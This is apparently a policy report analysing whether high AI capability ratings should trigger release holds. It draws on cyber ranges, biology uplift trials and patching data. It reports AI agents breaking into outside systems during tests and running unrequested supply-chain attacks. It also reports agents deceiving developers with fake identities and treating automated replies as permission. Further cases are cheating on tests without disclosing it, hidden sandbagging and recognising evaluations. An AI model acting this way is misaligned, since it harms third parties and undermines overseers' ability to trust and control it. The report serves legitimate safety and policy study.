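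After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, The Free Press Journal reported. Meta has also acknowledged that its AI hacked into another company's systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity more widely. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. METR and Redwood had also just found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, three weeks after the company resumed training under tighter controls. Some of the incidents may have been minor, but with so many organisations notified,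 the Hugging Face break-in was probably not an isolated event.

### Checks before training and internal use

OpenAI's September guidelines would move the main check to the training stage. Staff would have to argue in a written safety case that a frontier training run could safely continue. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI companies could use them to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

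thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, summarises what OpenAI wants the documents to cover. Staff would review the training tasks and the way they are graded, measure the model's alignment, and explain how they will contain and monitor it. They would record dissenting views. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run, and staff would need to be able to pause it or return to an earlier version of the model. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

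A review during training might have caught the problem behind the July break-in. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the research model. One agent, asked to recreate a program, found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it. The grading system rewarded the copy, which taught the model to do the same in future. The evidence was in OpenAI's records before the July test began, although the company found it only by searching with hindsight.

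The weakness of OpenAI's plan is that all three approvers work for OpenAI. thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. Outside assessors now provide a partial check. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo could therefore expose a bad safety case, but it has no power to stop a training run.

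Others would place a check before employees start using a model. OpenAI made Astra pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use, and Amodei's November principles would let the authorities block internal use. But a single check at this stage can miss a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had not caught. The company suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. This experience favours a gradual start with close monitoring over a single pass-or-fail review.

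### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. On 3 September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who tried to get around the ban or pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

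The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is so wide that a court could plausibly apply it to models already on sale, which outperform most people on many tests. The new agency would then have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors announced the bill without releasing its full text, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

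Sanders argues that companies promised to stop if their models became too dangerous but have taken no meaningful steps to keep those promises. He overstates his case, since OpenAI had paused some of its training only weeks earlier. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to restart, and Sanders wants to end that arrangement.

Amodei has called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's own plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams, he told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". The disagreement is partly about which danger is worse. A pause makes most sense to people who think companies cannot contain their next models at all, while Amodei believes they can if they slow down.

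### What a release hold would have prevented

A release hold would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because they happened while companies were training or testing their models. Even a hold on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have kept it out of the July test, which OpenAI ran internally on its own computers.

A hold could even cause more accidents of this kind if it led to more testing with safeguards switched off. A law that requires such tests should therefore also set standards for containing the models during testing.

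An earlier rule might have helped, especially after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its research system. An outside authority could have kept the tests closed until the company understood what had happened. But it might also have made the same mistake as OpenAI, whose incident managers did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered.

Congress could easily write a law that misses such cases. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might therefore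 not apply to an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

Supporters of a release hold can reply that accidents in testing and misuse by customers are different problems that need separate rules. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that customers' requests must normally pass. The company found that those safeguards would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. Better isolation and monitoring would address accidents of this kind, while refusals, classifiers and account checks address hostile customers. A release hold can be worth having to limit misuse even if it does nothing to prevent accidents in testing.

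METR's proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents would suit a separate rule for testing. Investigators would find out which safeguards were active, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

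The reply is right about the rules, but the two problems overlap. A customer's agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody intends any harm. Before OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its staff found that the model went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Customers would have run it on their own files and accounts, with far less isolation than a research laboratory can provide. Testing before release therefore needs to cover what a model does without being asked as well as what it will do for an attacker.

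## Whether a High rating tracks real danger

Using a High rating to trigger a hold makes sense only if models with that rating are more dangerous than models without it. The evidence on this is much better for cyber than for biology, where testers have to rely on harmless stand-ins.

### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help to novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of such help. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

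The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that researchers use to carry genes, not a dangerous pathogen. They received no instructions for the procedures and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

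Very few people completed the sequence, with 4 of 77 (5.2%) succeeding in the group with AI models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference of one person is not evidence that the models hindered people. On cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with models were also more likely to reach the step.

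Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect. The data are therefore consistent with no uplift, a modest uplift, or a rise to about two and a half times the original chance.

This is good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. Actual completion rates were lower than that, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

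The comparison suits OpenAI's threshold well. The threshold measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and a group with internet access but no AI models is about as close to that baseline as a trial in 2025 could get.

The trial's models are less suited to testing whether a High rating tracks real danger. For most of the trial, participants used o3 and other models of its generation, and OpenAI had rated o3 below High. Participants gained access to GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI rated High, on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. A weak result for models just under the threshold doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the models above it, and it gives little guidance about Astra, which came out a year later.

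Some of what held the novices back may also change. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a worst-case estimate. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even participants who finished did not show they could do the whole job.

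### Newer trials and people with more training

No laboratory trial of comparable size with a 2026 model appears to have been published by early December. Reflection, an AI developer, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. It ran a small exercise for its model Beam in which novices only wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and experts scored the plans. Such an exercise cannot show whether a plan would work or whether its author could carry it out.

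Reflection also compared Beam with Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, to see how much danger Beam's release would add to what people could already download. That is a sensible comparison for a developer about to release a model, but OpenAI's threshold uses the 2021 baseline instead.

Novices gain much more from AI models on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites a study in which novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks. The models in that study included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so they were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The larger gain, a factor of four compared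 with 1.4 in the laboratory, therefore probably comes from the kind of work rather than from better models. Most of the tests behind OpenAI's biology grades are also computer-based, which is a reason to expect the grades to overstate what a novice could do by hand.

The British government was more confident. In December 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Both findings could be right if they concern different work, since Hong's novices seemed to benefit from AI in cell culture but not in the full sequence.

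People with some training may benefit more than novices. The review argues that someone with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, while specialists gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that usually need an experienced biologist: programming laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA correctly.

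If trained people gain the most, the High threshold concerns the wrong group. The robot experiments also suggest how the obstacle that stopped Hong's novices might shrink, because someone who can have a machine do the pipetting needs less manual skill. A biology rating below High therefore does not show that a model is safe, though none of this is evidence that anyone has come close to making a weapon with a model's help.

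### Simulated attacks on company networks

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company's network and must complete a 32-step attack to take it over. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. The table shows UK AISI's results for some of the models released in the first half of 2026.

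| Model | Completed attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as tested in April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos come from UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The institute had initially credited GPT-5.5 with 2 completed attacks in 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With only ten attempts per model, a difference of one or two means little. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

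The Last Ones test network has no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. In a well-run company, a clumsy intruder might lose access within minutes. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

On 1 December, the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, in all 12. GPT-5.6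 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

These results support OpenAI's grading. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical, and a government body using its own test found a wide gap between them. Ratings for biological risk still lack this kind of independent check.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-defended company. Its computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off. A setup error let the models reach internal services from the start, though without login details. The network had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, and UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

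Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results from the simulated network do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, 2026). But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

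### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September, UK AISI published results on how OpenAI's models behave, rather than what they can do. It gave the models a security test with a limited scope, inside a simulation, and checked whether they attacked anything outside that scope. GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply chain attack, planting harmful code in software that others use, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

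Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It still occasionally attacked after the institute rewrote the instructions to state what was in scope.

This result calls for caution because the institute had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses a similar earlier case outside a simulation, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of UK AISI's own tests, run with internet access and some safety filters disabled. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that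 incident.

OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions overall. UK AISI found the reverse in its simulation. The two tests covered different situations, so both results can be correct, but an official who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a view of Astra. A High rating mostly concerns what a model can do, so it can't easily reflect either result.

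### What attackers use in practice

Real attacks provide evidence that simulations cannot. In July 2026 a programmer released ARTEX, a free tool that lets AI models run the stages of a break-in with little human help. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used it around the world since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that one campaign against South Korean financial institutions stole the personal data of about 67,000 people. In another, attackers compromised a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Some attackers gained privileged access to a network in under three hours.

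MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found that AI tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they target. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* likewise reports that Britain's NCSC found such tools exploiting leaked passwords and badly configured systems. This gain in speed and scale is close to the removal of bottlenecks that OpenAI's High threshold in cyber describes.

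However, the attackers mostly do not use the models that American developers rate High. ARTEX can run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and investigators at the security company CrowdStrike linked Claude to the South Korean campaign. But Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' systems that the FBI analysed. Attackers liked them because they were capable enough and cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when the user presented the work as security testing. A hold on High-rated American models would not have stopped most of these attacks.

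The damage so far is also far below the severe harm that OpenAI's ratings cover. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that the agents can run large campaigns for a few hundred dollars but still fail and report successes that never happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). A supporter of the rating can fairly reply that if weak models do this much, strong ones with equally poor guardrails would do more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that state-backed groups have also adopted the tool, and these groups have the money and skill to use better models if they can get them.

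Investigators often struggle to establish what part AI played in an attack. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The government had not identified the tools, so it was unclear whether the model behind them had a High rating. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) also cautioned against treating the government's assessment as a finished forensic finding.

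### How a grade can be wrong

Developers sometimes grade a model too high out of caution. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, and nearly 17 months later nobody has published a study that confirms or refutes the grade. OpenAI confirmed its provisional Critical rating for Astra in cyber in 25 days. A precautionary rating can therefore be resolved quickly in cyber but remain unresolved for several generations of models in biology.

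A grade can also be too low because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on its shorter cyber tasks to compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the institute removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too. In The Last Ones, models were still improving when they reached a limit of 100 million tokens.

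An attacker with more money, better supporting software or more patience may do better than the tester did. The model can also improve after the test. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in The Last Ones twice as often as the version UK AISI first tested. A law that relied on an early version's grade could allow the release of a much stronger version.

The third problem is that a model may recognise a test and then hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make it look safer than it is. UK AISI found how hard a test is to disguise when it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off environment. The agent named the institute and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its alignment tests of Astra can show. When testers pushed Astra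 to underperform on purpose, it could also do so without being detected. None of this shows that a model has spontaneously tricked its developer into giving it a lower rating, and no such case appears to be public.

Cheating can inflate a model's score, because a model that finds the answer key or exploits a fault in the test can appear to have solved a problem that is beyond it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every model UK AISI checked for cheating had tried it in cyber tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers can correct for cheating if they read the records of each run, but they can't rely on asking the models, which did not reliably disclose it. The right correction is not always obvious in cyber tests, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the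 exercise but has still shown some hacking ability.

A developer that gives a model a precautionary rating knows that the evidence is incomplete and can say so. Weak testing and models recognizing that they are being tested are more worrying for a legal trigger because they produce reassuringly low scores. A developer that wants to launch has little reason to investigate those scores.

### When a low grade pays

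At present, a developer loses little by grading a borderline model High, and the grade may even help sell the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's hacking abilities, and that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If a High grade triggered a compulsory hold, developers would instead have a reason to grade borderline models below High.

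Suppose a developer has ambiguous results for a new model (all figures here are invented). A High rating would require $20 million of extra safeguards. A rating below High would carry a 10% chance that someone later shows it was wrong, which would cost the company $500 million in lost business and legal trouble, for an expected cost of $50 million. Without a hold, the High rating is $30 million cheaper, and a company that cares only about money will choose it.

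If High-rated models are held for 30 days and each day of waiting costs the company $10 million, the cost of a High rating rises from $20 million to $320 million. The low grade still costs $50 million, so the company saves $270 million by grading low. With these figures, any hold longer than three days makes the low grade cheaper.

The table shows how other rules would change the choice.

| Rule | Cost of grading High | Expected cost of grading low | Cheaper grade |
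|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | $20 million | $50 million | High |
| Hold for High-rated models | $320 million | $50 million | Low |
| The same hold, with an outside check before release | $320 million | $239 million | Low |
| The same hold and check, plus a $150 million penalty | $320 million | $344 million | High |
| Hold for all large models | $320 million | $350 million | High |

In the third row, outside testers have a 70% chance of spotting a wrongly low grade before release. If they spot it, the developer pays the same $320 million that an honest grade would have cost. If they miss it, the developer is left with the original $50 million risk. A low grade therefore still costs less on average than an honest one, because being caught adds no penalty. A $150 million penalty for a grade that the testers overturn would be enough to make the honest grade cheaper. Without the outside check,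 the developer would have only a 10% chance of being caught, so the loss on exposure would have to exceed $3.2 billion to have the same effect.

A court may be reluctant to penalize a company for choosing the more convenient of two reasonable readings of an ambiguous result. But if the law punished every mistake, developers would have a reason to rate almost every model High, and the rating would no longer distinguish between them.

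A law could avoid this by letting outsiders assign the grade. That would give the developer's opinion much less weight, but the grade would still depend heavily on the developer's evidence. A company that wants a low grade can seek one without lying by running fewer tests, stopping before they show the model's full abilities, or declining to pay for a long laboratory study that might show a higher risk. Outside graders would therefore need access to the model without its safeguards, and enough time and computing power to run their own tests.

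If the hold applies to all large models, a low grade no longer spares the developer the 30-day wait. The remaining difference is the one that existed before the hold, $20 million against $50 million. But this rule also delays every harmless large model and gives developers a new reason to keep a model just under the size limit.

These calculations assume that a company cares only about money, which is too harsh. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though that meant costly monitoring and a more restricted launch. Employees who think a rating is dishonest can also resign or talk to the press, which raises the chance of exposure. But OpenAI had strong evidence about Astra, and anyone with access to the model could have found the same evidence. The incentive to underrate a model causes most of its harm when the evidence is weak enough to make a low rating defensible, and in 2026 that is the case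 much more often in biology than in cyber.

### Cyber and biology as legal triggers

In cyber, a High rating is a reasonably good reason to require an outside test. Testers can watch the model carry out an attack, and a government body can repeat the exercise within days or weeks, so a developer that rated a strong model too low could well be caught. The rating is a poor reason to prohibit a release outright, because it doesn't account for safeguards and nobody has yet published a test of these models against an alert security team. It also no longer distinguishes exceptional models, since nearly every new OpenAI flagship gets it. Judging by Zero Energy, a Critical rating now marks a sharper difference, and it would be a better trigger if lawmakers wanted an automatic hold only for exceptional models.

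That choice may not last long. UK AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and Haigh expects open models to have abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027. A trigger that depends on American companies' own ratings would not apply to a Chinese developer that doesn't use such a scale.

In its present form, the High rating for biology would make a poor legal trigger. It is based on a reasonable suspicion that a model can help novices, but the support comes mostly from computer-based tests, and the only large laboratory trial could not confirm it. A developer trying to avoid a hold could cite that trial, and officials would have trouble proving the developer wrong. The rating also focuses on novices, although people with some training may gain more.

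But waiting for proof would be worse, because a conclusive trial takes months and the models change in the meantime. A biological trigger could work if the law openly required only a well-founded suspicion of danger and covered the help a model gives to trained people as well as to novices. It would also need someone other than the developer to judge whether the suspicion was well founded, since the developer would lose from a delay.

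## What a hold gains and what it costs

Even an accurate High rating would justify a hold only if someone used the delay well. In cybersecurity, defenders can use it to repair software before attackers get the same model, but in biology they have much less to repair.

### What defenders did with a head start

The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, the restricted programme through which about 50 partners began using Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic, not a government, chose to restrict the model, but a government hold on general release would work in much the same way if it still gave defenders access.

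People usually cite 271 repaired flaws in the Firefox browser and more than 10,000 serious flaws across the partners' software as evidence of the programme's success. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirms the first figure. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* classes 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary browsing could trigger the high-severity flaws, but one is usually not enough to take over the browser because Firefox has several layers of protection.

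The second figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported on 22 May that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave no total for repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix their own software, so outsiders cannot count those repairs.

Mozilla shows how fast a well-staffed organisation can fix bugs. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. It had already built a system for finding and sorting bugs with earlier models, so it could start using Mythos immediately.

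Repairs have been far slower in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic scans this software itself and reports flaws to its maintainers. The table compares the May totals in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) with the November totals on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
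|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, as far as Anthropic knew. The known total had grown by roughly 100 patches a month since May. At that pace, a 30-day hold would allow time for about 100 more patches and a 90-day hold for about 300.

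The pace of fixes is uncertain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of its findings. VulnCheck sells security products, but even by Anthropic's higher figure, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found the shortage of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: many reports were recent, some patches went unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation had weakened by November, when every report in the May total was more than five months old but the number of patches was still less than half that total.

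Overload seems to be the better explanation. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that monthly security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine to roughly 70. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Weak reports make the problem worse. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Help Net Security found that only one of eight published flaws that Mythos rated critical kept that rating after review.

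A hold gives maintainers more time but no more staff. Paying people to check reports and write patches might help open-source software more than extending the hold by another month.

### From a patch to a protected user

A patch protects a system only once it is installed. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux that attackers could exploit remotely, without logging in. Developers fixed the core software in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October.

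Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Anthropic has found that Mythos Preview can do the same with many fixes.

These delays suggest roughly how long a hold must last to be useful. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. If the fix then takes another two weeks to reach users, a flaw that a defender reports on the first day of a 30-day hold will be closed just before the hold ends, but one reported in the second week will still be open. A 60-day or 90-day hold would leave time to fix many of the flaws found later.

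The benefit of a longer wait depends on whether the supply of flaws runs down. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Some of Firefox's defences also block whole classes of attack. Mythos repeatedly tried one way of escaping the browser's protections and failed each time, because an earlier design change had blocked it.

OpenAI's October scan of the Linux kernel, which produced the 948 exploits, is less encouraging. Hackaday reports that other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same general kind during the ten days the scan ran. At that pace, repairing all 948 would take about three months, provided nobody found any more. Mozilla may well be right about a single product with a large team, but across open-source software as a whole, most known flaws would probably remain unrepaired even after a 90-day hold.

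### Why biology is different

Defenders cannot protect people from a pathogen by sending out an update, as they can with vulnerable software. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. A vaccine also protects against only one disease, and officials would not know in advance which disease an attacker had chosen.

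For biological risk, the closest equivalent to a software patch is better screening of DNA orders. If, during a hold, testers found a new way around the screening, they could warn suppliers, who might close the gap within weeks. This would help only with suppliers that screen orders, and only against the methods the testers had found.

Software repairs made during a hold still protect users after the model is released, but a hold only delays biological risk unless the developer uses the time to make the model safer. As an invented example, suppose releasing a model would add a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. A 30-day hold alone would avoid about 0.08 percentage points of risk, once. If the developer used the month to build better classifiers that halved the risk, they would avoid about half a percentage point every year afterwards.

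The benefit therefore comes almost entirely from the work on safeguards, which may take a week or six months. A hold for biological risk would do more good if it ended when the safeguards passed a test rather than on a fixed date. A hold on an open-weight model gains little beyond the delay, because users can remove the safeguards.

### What testers can learn in 30, 60 or 90 days

Outside testers have learned a lot in short periods. METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face in six days, and the biosecurity specialists who examined ChatGPT agent each needed only a few hours. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to beat UK AISI's hardest simulated network, so testers with enough computing power could repeat that test many times in a month.

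Thirty days should be enough for most cyber tests and a first search for jailbreaks. If the testers find a serious jailbreak, the developer has to repair the safeguards and the testers have to attack them again. That second round is a good reason to allow 60 days, but only for the models that need it.

Even a 90-day hold would rarely settle the question in biology. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the laboratory work alone took 56 days. That is too long for a 30-day hold, and it would leave four days of a 60-day hold, or 34 days of a 90-day hold, to recruit participants and analyse the results. The new trial might also be as inconclusive as that one was. Developers would do better to start these trials during internal use, months before a planned release.

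A longer hold would not by itself give testers more working time for each model. Suppose CAISI had to test every frontier release from the five companies it has agreements with, and each company released a model every 49 days, the median gap between a leading laboratory's releases in 2026. A new model would arrive about every ten days. The centre would have about three models under review at any time with a 30-day hold, and about nine with a 90-day hold. Either way, its staff could give each model about ten days of combined attention. A longer hold would leave time for slow steps such as growing cells or rebuilding a classifier, but testing each model more thoroughly would require more testers.

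### What users and developers lose

During a hold, users go without whatever the new model can do that older ones can't. For defenders, the difference can be large. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the model also helped staff at one bank in Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

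Defenders without the newest model still have good tools. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Most of these customers were businesses fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers to fix it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

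Giving vetted defenders access during a hold would reduce the harm to defenders, but unevenly. Quartz (2026) reports that large American banks with access to Mythos passed what they learned to smaller banks without it. A small software company or hospital outside such a network might get nothing until general release. A hold triggered by a cyber rating would also keep the model from people with no interest in hacking, such as a chemist who wants help with a calculation.

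No developer appears to have published an estimate of what a 30-day hold would cost it. The loss depends on whether officials hold one model or every new model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would earn $200 million a month for six months, until its successor replaced it. If officials delay only that model by a month, it has five months on sale and the company loses $200 million. If they delay every model by a month, the successor also arrives a month late, so each model still gets its six months. The company then loses about a month's income once, when the rule begins, rather than at every launch. This calculation leaves out the income lost if customers switch to a rival during the hold, which could be larger.

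### How much of the lead a hold uses up

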